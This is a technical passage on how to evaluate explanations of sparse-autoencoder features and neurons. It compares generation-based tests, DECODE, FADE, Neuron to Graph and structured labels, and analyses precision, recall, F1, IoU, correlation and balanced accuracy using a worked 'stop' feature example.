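A natural way to tell them apart is to generate one set of texts from the label and another from activating examples, then compare how many in each set activate the feature. The two sets need the same generator, text length and activation threshold. If the label-based texts had to reach half the feature's maximum activation while the example-based texts only had to exceed zero, the label would look bad just because its texts were held to a stricter threshold.

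| | Most example-based texts activate the feature | Few example-based texts activate the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Most label-based texts activate it** | The label is precise and the feature is reliable. The label may still be narrow. | The label probably names one part of what the feature responds to, or the generator has misread the examples. |
| **Few label-based texts activate it** | The label is too broad or wrong. Rewrite it. | The feature may be unreliable, or it may depend on a condition that the generator missed. |

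Both problems can occur together. If the feature stays inactive on texts unlike its examples, then

label-based rate ≈ g × s

where s is the feature's sensitivity and g is the share of label-based texts that resemble the activating examples. For "the word stop", g is 0.2 and s is 1, so two texts in ten activate the feature. Now suppose another feature absorbs half of the "don't stop" and "won't stop" contexts, so that s is 0.5. "The word stop" falls to 0.1, and even "stop after don't or won't" reaches only 0.5. Dividing the label-based rate by the sensitivity recovers g, which is 0.2 for the first label and 1 for the second. The second label is therefore as good as a label for this feature can reasonably be.

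With ten texts in each set, only large differences are informative. Two activations in one set against ten in the other is clear evidence of a bad label, but five against eight could easily be chance. Using fifty texts in each set would take little more work and give a much better estimate of g.

When both rates are low, the next step is to compare the texts that activated the feature with those that didn't, and look for a rule that separates them. A language model can propose the rule, but someone has to test it on new texts. If a simple rule holds up, such as "only when 'board' is the likely next word", the feature was reliable and the label named the wrong concept. If the misses look arbitrary, the researcher can check which other features activate on them. A feature specific to the missed words would suggest absorption.

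The oddest result is few failures among texts generated from the label but many among texts generated from examples. This could happen with the feature for "buffer" and "Buffy" if its label mentioned only buffers. Texts about buffers would activate the feature, but a generator that saw examples of both words might look for a shared meaning and write about neither. Reading the example-based texts should show whether this happened.

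### Comparison with DECODE

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead has experts diagnose failures by reading the evidence. Its visual tool shows each feature's activating passages with labels from three language models and three scores per label, all based on real text. Experts first look for pairs of features that divide a concept arbitrarily, then judge whether the labels fit, and finally decide what went wrong with those that don't. A classifier trained on their decisions then sorts the remaining features.

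The table shows roughly what results to expect from the two generation tests for each DECODE category, and how many of the 16,384 features in a Gemma-2-9B SAE were assigned to it in three experts' sessions.

| DECODE category | Source of failure | Expected result of the generation tests | Features, range across experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Well-explained** | none | both high, unless the label is broad | 7,319–8,403 |
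| **Missed syntax** (the label omits a pattern in the words' form) | label | label-based low, example-based high | 70–1,187 |
| **Missed context** (the label omits a topic, domain or tone) | label | label-based low, example-based high | 243–731 |
| **Incoherent splitting** | SAE | both reduced, if the texts include the missing part | 18–57 |
| **Noisy activation** (the passages share no pattern) | SAE | usually both low | 7,123–7,613 |

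In one example of incoherent splitting, a feature activates on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own feature. Each feature looks fine alone, and an expert noticed the problem only by reading the two features' passages side by side. Example-based generation would reveal the problem only if the generator happened to write "state", so comparing the two features works better here.

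However, DECODE can miss absorbing features, because by default it shows experts only pairs of features whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.40. An absorbing feature and the feature it replaces may fall below that threshold. For example, the direction of the "short" feature had a similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S". This may be one reason the experts found so little incoherent splitting. DECODE also has no category for a feature whose passages share a clear pattern but which does not activate on similar texts for some other reason, such as the TopK cut-off. Such a feature would probably count as well-explained.

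All three experts found that noisy activation was the most common failure, affecting nearly half the features. A noisy feature activates on passages with nothing in common. Tian and colleagues found low sensitivity in only 6% of interpretable features, but they were measuring a different failure and had already excluded features with low interpretability scores.

The attributions for individual features are not very reliable. Kim and colleagues compared them with a reference set of 233 features, which one author categorized with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Each of the three experts, including the classifier, had an average F1 of 0.37 to 0.41 across the five categories, barely above the 0.36 of a rule that used only the scores. Combining all three raised it to 0.62. The experts disagreed most about whether a label had missed syntax or context, which matters less for telling a bad label from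 an unreliable feature because both are faults in the label.

DECODE's evidence consists of fixed passages, so an expert who suspects that a feature responds to something narrower than its label can't test this. One of the three experts asked for a way to enter new text and see whether the feature activates.

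## Measuring precision and recall for the same explanation

Detection tests rarely reveal that a label is too broad, and generation tests rarely reveal that one is too narrow, so an evaluator who wants to measure both precision and recall has to test the same label in two ways. In 2023, Huang and colleagues ran an early evaluation of this kind on natural-language labels and found that highly rated labels were often both too broad and too narrow.

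### An audit of GPT-4's best labels

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write labels for GPT-2 XL neurons. About 1,700 of those labels, or 0.6%, had a simulation score of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues audited a random sample of 300 of these high-scoring labels.

To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or short phrases that fit the label, then write a sentence around each one. For a label about words expressing appreciation, importance or overlooking, the list included "grateful", "vital" and "ignore". They ran the sentences through GPT-2 XL and checked whether the neuron activated on the listed word.

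To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron activated, and asked GPT-3.5 which of them fit the label. One prompt lists 20 words for the label "color-related words". GPT-3.5 picked "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue", and left out the other 15, including "north", "san", "hawaii" and "phoenix". Many of the 20 can begin or form a place name, so color may not be what they have in common. The prompt shows the words without their sentences, so it would not suit a label that depends on context, such as "stop after don't".

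Because both halves of the audit rely on GPT-3.5, Huang and colleagues checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. Most mistakes involved labels about spelling, and for those labels they used a program to decide which strings fit. They also removed incorrect and ambiguous sentences.

The 300 labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. On average, over a third of the texts that fit a label didn't activate the neuron, and half of the activations were on texts that didn't fit the label. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so the original labels did contain information about their neurons. Labels about the form of words had a higher precision (0.78) than the rest (0.62).

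The correlation between F1 and the original simulation score was −0.1. All 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation, so this doesn't show that simulation scores are useless in general. But among the best-scoring labels, a higher score was no reason to trust a label more. The original test could miss both kinds of error because it used few random excerpts and was biased towards strong activations.

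The table gives examples of both errors.

| Label | Activates as predicted | Fits the label but does not activate | Activates outside the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"years, specifically four-digit years"** | "1959" | "2003" | a sentence about revamping a website |
| **"color-related words"** | a sky in violet and pink | "magenta" | a sentence about opening a bakery |
| **"reflexive pronouns related to people or entities"** | "themselves" | "herself" | a sentence about turning a doorknob |
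| **"the word 'most' and words related to comparison"** | "most people" | "the most talented artist" | a sentence about hostility |

Examining the two kinds of error together can show how to correct a label. The "days of the week" neuron also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", while the days it missed did not follow "on". The label omits the preceding "on", which explains both kinds of error. A label such as "a weekday or website after 'on'" would probably have higher precision and recall.

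In other cases, the label named only one end of a scale. Huang and colleagues read 100 labels with recall errors and found at least six where the neuron also activated on opposites, such as "above" for a label about "below". For the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", they wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective, such as a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron's activations had a similar distribution for small and large changes, so a label about the size of changes would be better. But most recall errors came from words that were unrelated to the label and formed coherent groups, as expected from polysemantic neurons.

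Using several neurons with similar labels worked only slightly better than using random neurons. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of neurons with similar labels to predict whether a text fit a label. The average F1 rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16, but a classifier trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69. To test whether neurons had a causal effect, they separately replaced neurons' activations with values from other inputs. On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's labels affected the output about as much as random ones.

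Anyone copying this design should calculate each rate on its own half of the data. The audit's formulas define both rates over one test set containing both kinds of sentence, and pooling the halves can inflate the results. Suppose the label "the word stop" has 20 generated sentences, four of which activate the feature, and 20 activating passages from the corpus, all containing "stop". Precision on the generated half is 4/20 = 0.2. In the pooled set, 24 of the 40 texts that fit the label activate the feature, so precision appears to be 0.6. If the audit pooled its data this way, the true rates may be even lower than 0.64 and 0.50.

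### Replacing sentences with token patterns

Gao and colleagues criticize the simulation score of Bills and colleagues for depending too heavily on recall. They wanted to measure precision as well, but found it extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator. So they used Neuron to Graph (N2G), a method that produces explanations a simple program can apply.

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, introduced the method to turn a neuron's strongest activations into a searchable collection of token patterns:

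1. Find the token with the highest activation in a passage, and keep only as much of the text before it as the neuron needs to reach half that activation.
2. Replace each remaining token with a padding token to see which ones matter.
3. Use a small language model to suggest substitutes for the important tokens, and keep those that still produce at least half the activation.
4. Store the results as patterns, with wildcards for tokens that must be present but whose identity doesn't matter.

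For the "stop" feature, this method might shorten "we told them please don't stop" to "don't stop", then find "won't stop" as a variant. The result predicts activations without a language model, so testing it on a very large amount of text takes little compute.

For each neuron, Foote and colleagues built the patterns from ten strongly activating passages and used another ten to calculate precision, recall and F1 for individual tokens. A token counted as active if its activation was at least half the neuron's maximum. The test passages contain plenty of inactive tokens, but these all come from documents that activate the neuron strongly, so a pattern could have high precision in this test even if it also matches text in quite different documents.

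Gao and colleagues built their patterns from up to 16 randomly chosen activations of each SAE feature and used another 16 to measure recall, so weak activations also counted. In one example, a feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they were reliable when they matched but missed almost half of the activations. Another feature's patterns had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, possibly because the feature is noisy or depends on meaning, which token patterns can't express.

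A low recall can also come from the SAE. Gao and colleagues compared their TopK design with SAEs that use a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves other values unchanged. At a similar number of active features, TopK had more than 1.5 times the recall of the ReLU SAEs and more than 0.9 times their precision. They take this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations. Spurious activations follow no pattern, so no label can cover them, and they lower the recall of every label.

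Features that are active on many tokens cause the opposite problem, because even a trivial explanation scores well. Gao and colleagues found a feature in their GPT-2 SAEs that activates more as the context goes on, and is active on about 40% of tokens. The label "any text" would have a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1 for this feature, for an F1 of 0.57, which is about the same as the average in the audit of GPT-4's labels.

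To address this, Gao and colleagues also measured how much of the language model's performance survives when explanations replace the features. For each feature, they multiplied the activation s that N2G predicted by a constant c, chosen to bring it as close as possible to the true activation a. Minimizing the average of (a − cs)² gives

c = E[sa] / E[s²]

They then rebuilt the model's internal activations from these predictions and measured how well the model predicted the next token with them. False positives and missed activations both worsen the model's performance, and missed activations matter more for features that are active often. For GPT-2, the N2G explanations preserved more performance than a baseline that used only pairs of adjacent tokens. But the score describes a whole SAE, so a researcher can't use it to identify which labels to rewrite.

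### Four scores in FADE

FADE, the framework of Puri and colleagues, tests natural-language labels on both generated and real text. It gives each label four scores between 0 and 1. Two of them use a rescaled AUROC,

G = |2 × AUROC − 1|

so guessing scores about 0 and perfect separation scores 1. The absolute value also gives a high score to a neuron that represents a concept by activating less. SAE features are usually at exactly zero, so ties matter. An evaluator who gave ties no credit would calculate |2 × 0 − 1| = 1 for a feature that never activates, and should count each tie as half instead.

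*Clarity* compares how strongly the unit activates on texts that a language model generates from the label and on the whole evaluation corpus. It is low if the generated texts don't activate the unit more than ordinary text does, so it detects broad or incorrect labels.

*Responsiveness* uses real passages. Puri and colleagues took 50 passages from the unit's strongest activations and 450 from four lower ranges. GPT-4o mini rated each passage 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept. They discarded the passages rated 1 as ambiguous and calculated G for the rest. A low score means that passages with the concept activate the unit about as much as passages without it.

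*Purity* uses the same ratings to check whether the strongest activations all belong to the concept. It sorts the passages by activation and computes the average precision,

AP = Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) p_j

where p_j is the share of passages above cut-off j that contain the concept, and r_j is the share of all concept passages that are above it. Puri and colleagues treat the unit as the classifier, so their precision p_j is the label's recall in the terms used here. Low purity often means that the unit also activates strongly on something the label leaves out.

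*Faithfulness* measures the unit's effect on the output. The evaluator scales the unit's activation by several factors while the model continues 50 texts, then rates the continuations. If R₀ is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the activation is zero, and R_max is the largest share at any setting, the score is (R_max − R₀)/(1 − R₀), or zero if that is negative. The score can be used to detect labels that describe what activates a unit but not what the unit does, which precision and recall cannot reveal.

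The table shows approximate expected scores for the "stop" feature on the first three measures. The calculation assumes that the generated texts resemble corpus texts that fit the label, that the ratings are correct, and that "don't stop" and "won't stop" activate the feature equally. Under these assumptions, about 54 of the 500 real passages would activate the feature.

| Label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
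|---|---|---|---|
| **"stop after don't or won't"** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **"the word stop"** | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| **"stop after don't"** | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| **A label that fits all activating text and 30% of other text** | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| **An unrelated label that fits 1% of the corpus** | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Only clarity is clearly low for the broad label "the word stop", and only purity is clearly low for the narrow label "stop after don't". Responsiveness changes little for either, though it is low for labels that are unrelated or extremely broad. Two examples from Puri and colleagues agree with this. In one, the label "belt" for the "under someone's belt" feature had low clarity but high responsiveness and purity. In the other, the label was so broad that responsiveness and purity were low too. Low purity alone therefore does not prove that a label is narrow, and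 an evaluator also needs to check that responsiveness is high.

FADE also independently supports the audit's finding about simulation scores. Puri and colleagues evaluated existing labels for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores had only marginally better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and worse purity.

Labels for larger SAEs scored lower, mainly on clarity. When the number of features rose from about 16,000 to 65,000, the average clarity of Neuronpedia's labels fell from 0.43 to 0.29, while responsiveness fell from 0.67 to 0.64 and purity from 0.60 to 0.56. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes each one harder to describe exactly. Labels would then be too broad, which would lower clarity. Lower feature sensitivity could also reduce clarity, and FADE does not distinguish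 between the two causes.

### Labels in a structured language

Measuring precision or recall requires deciding which texts fit the label, and natural language often leaves this unclear. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. Over 30% of the labels by Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to", which can be read broadly or narrowly. Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language instead.

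Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed one for this purpose. A label can specify an exact string (a symbol), any form of a word (a lexeme) or a category of meaning (a field). It can also combine these in sequence, offer alternatives or require a context. A label for the "stop" feature could be

([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]

which leaves less room for interpretation than most sentences would.

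They compared these structured labels with two kinds of natural-language label, all written by GPT-4o mini. The prompt for one kind showed 20 passages with the activating tokens marked. The prompt for the other showed five passages as lists of tokens with activation values, as Bills and colleagues had done. The table gives average FADE scores for 100 features per layer.

| SAE | Score | Structured labels | From marked passages | From token lists |
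|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2, 25,000 features** | Clarity | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| | Responsiveness | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| | Purity | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| **Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 features** | Clarity | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| | Responsiveness | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| | Purity | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| **Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 features** | Clarity | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| | Responsiveness | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
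| | Purity | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that structured labels are as accurate as natural language, but their results support this for clarity and not for purity. On clarity, structured labels came within 0.02 of the best natural-language labels or beat them. Their purity was 0.12 to 0.19 lower than that of labels from marked passages, and also lower than that of labels from token lists. Structured labels are most likely precise but leave out some of what activates the feature.

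The scorer may also have misread the notation, which it had learned only from a short description. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that models make such mistakes. But when they used the stronger GPT-4o to write and score labels for 520 GPT-2 features, the gap in purity was 0.12, almost the same as the 0.13 with GPT-4o mini. If misreading were the main cause, a stronger model should have narrowed the gap more.

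Their user study is a small two-sided test in which people replace the generator. For each label, 24 AI experts from their organization wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. For 9 of 12 features, structured labels separated the two kinds of phrase at least as well as natural-language labels. One participant read a natural-language label about hours in the "p.m." format to mean any time in the evening and left out the "p.m." that the feature needed. The structured version required those characters, and everyone included them. But the short structured label for "days of the week" also misled many people, who wrote just "Monday". This activated the feature only slightly, because the feature responded mainly to days within full sentences.

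### Precision and recall from different texts

The audit took its precision from generated sentences and its recall from a corpus. The F1 calculated from them therefore describes neither collection of text. Within a single corpus, the two rates are connected. Let f be the share of texts that fit the label and a the feature's activation frequency. The share of texts that both fit and activate is precision × f, and it is also recall × a, so

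precision = recall × a / f

For "the word stop", the equation gives a precision of 1 × 0.002/0.01 = 0.2. Precision measured on generated text need not satisfy the equation. If a generator that produces "don't stop" unusually often raised precision to 0.5, the F1 would be 0.67, twice the corpus value of 0.33.

The error can make precision look too high or too low. EleutherAI points out that a generator may write only "don't stop" and never "won't stop", which would hide a failure on the second phrase. Listing 20 different words, as in the audit, can have the opposite effect because rare words count as much as common ones. If a neuron activates on every common color word but not on "magenta" or other rare ones, its label has higher precision in ordinary text than in the list. The corpus figure matters more to someone using the neuron to search ordinary text, while the list is more informative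 about whether the neuron represents color in general.

Evaluators still have good reason to combine the two. Corpus precision is hard to measure for a rare concept, whereas generated text supplies as many examples as needed. Each measurement also detects errors that the other misses, so a label has to do reasonably well on both to get a high F1. This F1 is useful for ranking labels as long as every label goes through the same procedure, but it doesn't estimate how often a label will be right in a corpus. Evaluators should report both rates and their sources alongside it. They can also measure the mismatch on a few labels, such as "the word stop", for which a text search finds every match in the corpus.

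### Judge errors on rare concepts

Taking both rates from one corpus avoids the mismatch, but it requires an extremely accurate judge. Suppose a language model judges all 100,000 contexts against the correct label, "stop after don't or won't". It accepts all 200 that fit, and wrongly accepts 1% of the other 99,800. That adds 998 contexts, none of which activates the feature, so measured precision is

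200 / (200 + 998) ≈ 0.17

when the true value is 1. For a measured precision of at least 0.9, the judge could wrongly accept only about one negative in 4,500. A rarer feature would need an even better judge.

The same judge would also hide most of the differences between labels.

| Label | True precision | Measured precision | True recall | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"stop after don't or won't"** | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
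| **"the word stop"** | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| **"stop after don't"** | 1 | 0.11 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

"Stop after don't" is perfectly precise, but it now looks hardly better than "the word stop". Recall barely changes because it depends only on the 200 activating contexts, where the judge has few chances to wrongly accept one.

An error rate of 1% is realistic. Puri and colleagues compared several judges with GPT-4o, which rated about 243,000 passages as not containing the concept. GPT-4o mini agreed on 93.4% of them. It presumably rated some of the other 6.6% "partial", which FADE discards, but if it gave just one in six of them the top rating, it would wrongly accept about 1% of the passages. Some of the disagreements may be GPT-4o's mistakes.

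FADE reduces the effect of these errors by including many activating passages. With 54 active and 446 inactive passages, a 1% error rate produces only four or five false acceptances, so a correct label still has a precision of about 0.92 in the sample, though not in the corpus. Reweighting the sample to represent the corpus would give each false acceptance a large weight and bring the problem back.

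Subtracting the expected number of errors is not practical either. In the example, the judge accepts 1,198 contexts. If the evaluator estimates the error rate at 0.9% instead of 1%, about 300 contexts remain, and precision appears to be 0.67. With an estimate of 1.1%, only 100 remain, fewer than the 200 that both fit and activate. Estimating a 1% error rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 40,000 passages with known answers.

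Checking the accepted passages again is more efficient. A second judge with the same error rate and independent mistakes would leave only about 10 of the 998 false acceptances, raising measured precision to 0.95. But two language models will often make the same mistakes, so a person should read a sample of the passages that both accept.

Generated text largely avoids the problem because nearly all of it is supposed to fit the label. If 5% of the generated sentences don't fit and fail to activate the feature, a perfect label still has a measured precision of 0.95. This is another reason to use generated text, at least for rare concepts, even though it differs from corpus text.

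### Revising a label from both rates

An evaluator who knows both precision and recall can usually decide how to change a label, though no universal cut-off separates high rates from low ones. Precision can't be much higher than the feature's sensitivity, so if precision is low, the evaluator should run the example-based test before rewriting the label. The evaluator should then base any revision on the errors and test it on a new set of texts.

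| Precision | Recall | Usual FADE pattern | Likely problem | How to revise the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | **High** | high clarity and purity | none found | Keep it, after testing near misses and weak activations. |
| **High** | **Low** | high clarity, low purity | The label is narrow, or the unit is polysemantic. | Widen it to cover the missed activations, as from "small changes" to "the size of changes". List unrelated concepts separately. |
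| **Low** | **High** | low clarity, high purity unless the label is extremely broad | The label is broad, or the feature is unreliable. | If the feature is reliable, add the condition that separates active from inactive texts, such as "after don't or won't". |
| **Low** | **Low** | low clarity and purity | The label names the wrong concept, or the unit has no clear one. | Start again from both lists of errors, looking for one rule that explains them, such as "after 'on'". If none holds up on new text, leave the unit unlabeled. |

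## Combining precision and recall in one score

Someone checking a single label can read its precision and recall side by side. One number makes it easier to rank thousands of labels or compare methods of writing them, but the common scores rank labels differently. For the "stop" feature, F1 is higher for the narrow label "stop after don't", while balanced accuracy is higher for the broad label "the word stop".

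### F1 and intersection over union

Let TP, FP, FN and TN be the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the smaller of the two, so a label can't have a high F1 if either one is low. For the "stop" feature, the label "any text" has a precision of 0.002 and a recall of 1. The ordinary average of these is 0.501, but F1 is 0.004.

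F1 is hard to interpret as a proportion. Precision and recall are shares of different groups of texts, so an average of them is not the probability of anything, as Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F∗: An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, point out. They propose a transformed F1 that does have a plain meaning. It is the same as *intersection over union* (IoU), also called the Jaccard index. Of all the texts that fit the label, activate the unit or both, IoU is the share that do both:

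IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) describes the difference between F1 and IoU in terms of sets. Both scores divide the number of texts that fit the explanation and also activate the neuron. F1 divides it by the average size of the two sets, and IoU divides it by the size of their union. The explanation "the word stop" fits 1,000 texts, including all 200 that activate the neuron, so F1 is 200/600 = 0.33 and IoU is 200/1,000 = 0.2. "Stop after don't" fits 120 texts, all of them among the 200 that activate the neuron, so F1 is 120/160 = 0.75 and IoU is 120/200 = 0.6.

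Dividing the numerator and denominator of F1 by TP + FP + FN turns the numerator into 2 IoU. The denominator contains one extra TP, so it becomes 1 + IoU:

F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU)

The right side increases whenever IoU increases. F1 and IoU therefore rank labels in the same order, so an evaluator who only wants to pick the better label can use either.

IoU and F1 can rank two methods differently when averaged over many labels. Suppose one method produces a perfect label and a useless one, with IoUs of 1 and 0, while another produces two labels that each have an IoU of 0.4. The first method has the higher average IoU, 0.5 compared with 0.4. But an IoU of 0.4 corresponds to an F1 of 0.57, so the second method has the higher average F1, 0.57 compared with 0.5.

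The combined score also depends on whether F1 is calculated before or after averaging across labels. If half of a method's labels have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, and the other half have the reverse, every label has an F1 of 0.33. But precision and recall both average 0.6, so an F1 calculated from those averages is 0.6. Calculating F1 for each label before averaging avoids this inflation, and *SynthSAEBench* does the same for its SAE features. In the audit of GPT-4's labels by Huang and colleagues, the reported F1 of 0.56 is exactly the harmonic mean of the average precision and recall. An average of the 300 separate F1 scores would almost certainly be lower, so the typical label in that audit may have an F1 below 0.56.

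### Correlation

The Pearson correlation is the score that Bills and colleagues used for simulation, but it works with any ratings. For text i, let aᵢ be the unit's activation and cᵢ a rating of how well the text fits the label. With ā and c̄ as the averages,

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²)

Unlike F1, correlation needs no threshold for either the activations or the ratings.

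When both are simply yes or no, the formula reduces to one based on the four counts, known as the Matthews correlation coefficient:

r = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

This gives 0.45 for "the word stop" and 0.77 for "stop after don't". The numbers are easier to understand after dividing the numerator and denominator by TN. The terms FP/TN and FN/TN are then close to zero for a rarely active unit with a label that fits little of the corpus, which leaves

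r ≈ TP / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)) = √(precision × recall)

Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves that the MCC converges to this mean as the number of true negatives grows, and notes that ecologists knew the result under other names. In the "stop" example, the geometric means are √0.2 ≈ 0.45 and √0.6 ≈ 0.77, and the MCC values are already very close to them.

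For a rare feature, correlation is therefore close to the geometric mean of precision and recall. A large gap between the two lowers the geometric mean less than it lowers the harmonic mean, F1. A label with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25 has a correlation of about 0.5 and an F1 of 0.4. A label with precision and recall both at 0.45 scores about 0.45 on each measure, so the first label ranks higher by correlation but lower by F1.

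### Scores for graded ratings

A judge often gives each text a rating, such as a probability that it fits. AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) both score the order that these ratings put the texts in. AUPRC is the average precision that FADE uses for purity, but with the roles exchanged, since it orders texts by rating and treats the activation as the ground truth. The evaluator multiplies the precision at each cut-off by the gain in recall since the previous cut-off, then adds up the products. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* uses the name "average precision" for SAEBench's score, but that score's formula is plain accuracy.

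With yes-or-no judgements, there are only two cut-offs. The evaluator can accept the texts that fit, or accept everything, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the activation frequency a. So

AUPRC = precision × recall + a × (1 − recall)

For a rare unit the last term hardly matters. AUROC, on the same judgements, equals balanced accuracy, which is

½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

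The table compares all these scores on the full corpus of 100,000 contexts.

| Score | "the word stop" | "stop after don't" |
|---|---|---|
| **F1** | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| **IoU** | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **Pearson correlation** | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| **AUPRC** | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **Balanced accuracy and AUROC** | 0.996 | 0.80 |
| **Accuracy** | 0.992 | 0.999 |

### Why balanced accuracy reverses the order

As in the detection tests, balanced accuracy lowers the score of "the word stop" by only 0.004 for its false positives, but lowers the score of "stop after don't" by 0.2 for the activations it misses. The penalties differ because balanced accuracy divides false positives by the 99,800 inactive contexts and missed activations by the 200 active ones.

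One missed activation lowers balanced accuracy as much as 99,800/200 = 499 false positives. F1 treats the two errors equally because FP and FN each appear once in its denominator. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) states more generally that balanced accuracy cannot detect poor precision when one class is rare.

The size of the effect depends on how many contexts match neither label. Removing contexts without "stop" from the corpus would not change F1, but it would make the false positives a larger share of the inactive contexts. Once fewer than 2,000 inactive contexts remained, the loss for "the word stop" would exceed 0.2, and "stop after don't" would have the higher balanced accuracy. The feature would then be active in more than 9% of the corpus, far more often than most SAE features.

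Swapping the roles of label and unit produces the opposite bias. *Inverse balanced accuracy* averages precision with the unit's rate of inactivity on texts that don't fit the label. It gives "the word stop" a score of 0.6 and "stop after don't" a score of 0.9996, even though the second label misses two fifths of the activations.

### Two tests for scores

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general check on scores. They collected 18 metrics and evaluations from 19 earlier studies and asked whether each can tell a correct label from one that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues start with a unit, a concept that describes it, and a mark on every input saying whether the concept is present. They then change the marks in two ways:

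- In the *missing-labels test*, they remove each positive mark with probability one half. The concept now behaves like a narrow label.
- In the *extra-labels test*, they add positive marks to randomly chosen inputs until there are about twice as many. The concept now behaves like a broad label.

A useful score should fall in both tests. To compare scores with different ranges, Oikarinen and colleagues rescale each to run from 0 to 1 and count only falls greater than 0.001. A score passes if it falls for more than 90% of units in both tests, on both real and simulated units.

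The simulated units are ideal, in that they activate on exactly the inputs that contain the concept. For such a unit, the result follows from a short calculation. Let γ be its activation frequency, and write the four counts as shares of the inputs. Removing half the marks leaves TP = γ/2, FN = γ/2 and FP = 0, so

F1 = γ / (γ + γ/2) = 2/3

Doubling the marks gives TP = γ, FP = γ and FN = 0, so

F1 = 2γ / (2γ + γ) = 2/3

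F1 falls from 1 to 2/3 in both tests. The frequency γ cancels, so the drop is just as large for a unit that activates once in a million inputs.

Balanced accuracy falls to ½(½ + 1) = ¾ in the missing-labels test, whatever the frequency. In the extra-labels test recall stays at 1. Of the share 1 − γ of inputs that are inactive, 1 − 2γ remain unmarked, so balanced accuracy is

½ [1 + (1 − 2γ)/(1 − γ)] = 1 − γ / (2(1 − γ))

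Here the loss decreases as γ decreases. It is 0.056 for a unit active on 10% of inputs, 0.001 for a unit active as rarely as the "stop" feature, and 0.00005 for a unit active on 0.01% of inputs.

| Score | Loss when half the marks are missing | Loss when the marks are doubled |
|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Precision** | 0 | 1/2 |
| **F1** | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **IoU** | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Correlation, for small γ** | about 0.29 | about 0.29 |
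| **Accuracy** | γ/2 | γ |
| **Balanced accuracy** | 1/4 | γ/(2(1 − γ)) |
| **Inverse balanced accuracy** | γ/(2(2 − γ)) | 1/4 |

Correlation falls by 1 − √0.5, or about 0.29, because either precision or recall has halved. Oikarinen and colleagues report a drop of about 0.15 because they rescale correlation from its range of −1 to 1, which halves every difference.

The 0.001 cut-off is arbitrary, but the paper also gives a definition without one. Under this definition, a score passes if its loss is at least some fixed positive minimum at every activation frequency. F1 passes with any minimum below 1/3. Accuracy and balanced accuracy fail however small the minimum is, because a unit that activates rarely enough will always produce a smaller loss.

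### Results on real units

The experiments covered eight groups of units in vision and language models, including output neurons, hidden neurons and linear probes, which are directions trained to detect a concept. The table shows how often each score fell, averaged over the groups. "Top-and-random" means the evaluator used only 25 of the most strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones.

| Score | Falls with missing marks | Falls with extra marks | Overall result |
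|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation** | 99% | 100% | passes |
| **Cosine similarity** | 99% | 99% | passes |
| **AUPRC** | 96% | 99% | passes |
| **F1 and IoU** | 94% | 100% | pass |
| **Recall** | 99% | 0% | misses broad labels |
| **Balanced accuracy** | 99% | 54% | misses broad labels |
| **AUROC** | 95% | 59% | misses broad labels |
| **Correlation, top-and-random** | 88% | 60% | misses broad labels |
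| **Precision** | 46% | 100% | misses narrow labels |
| **Inverse balanced accuracy** | 64% | 100% | misses narrow labels |
| **Inverse AUROC** | 53% | 100% | misses narrow labels |
| **Mean activation difference** | 60% | 99% | misses narrow labels |
| **Accuracy** | 24% | 70% | fails both tests |
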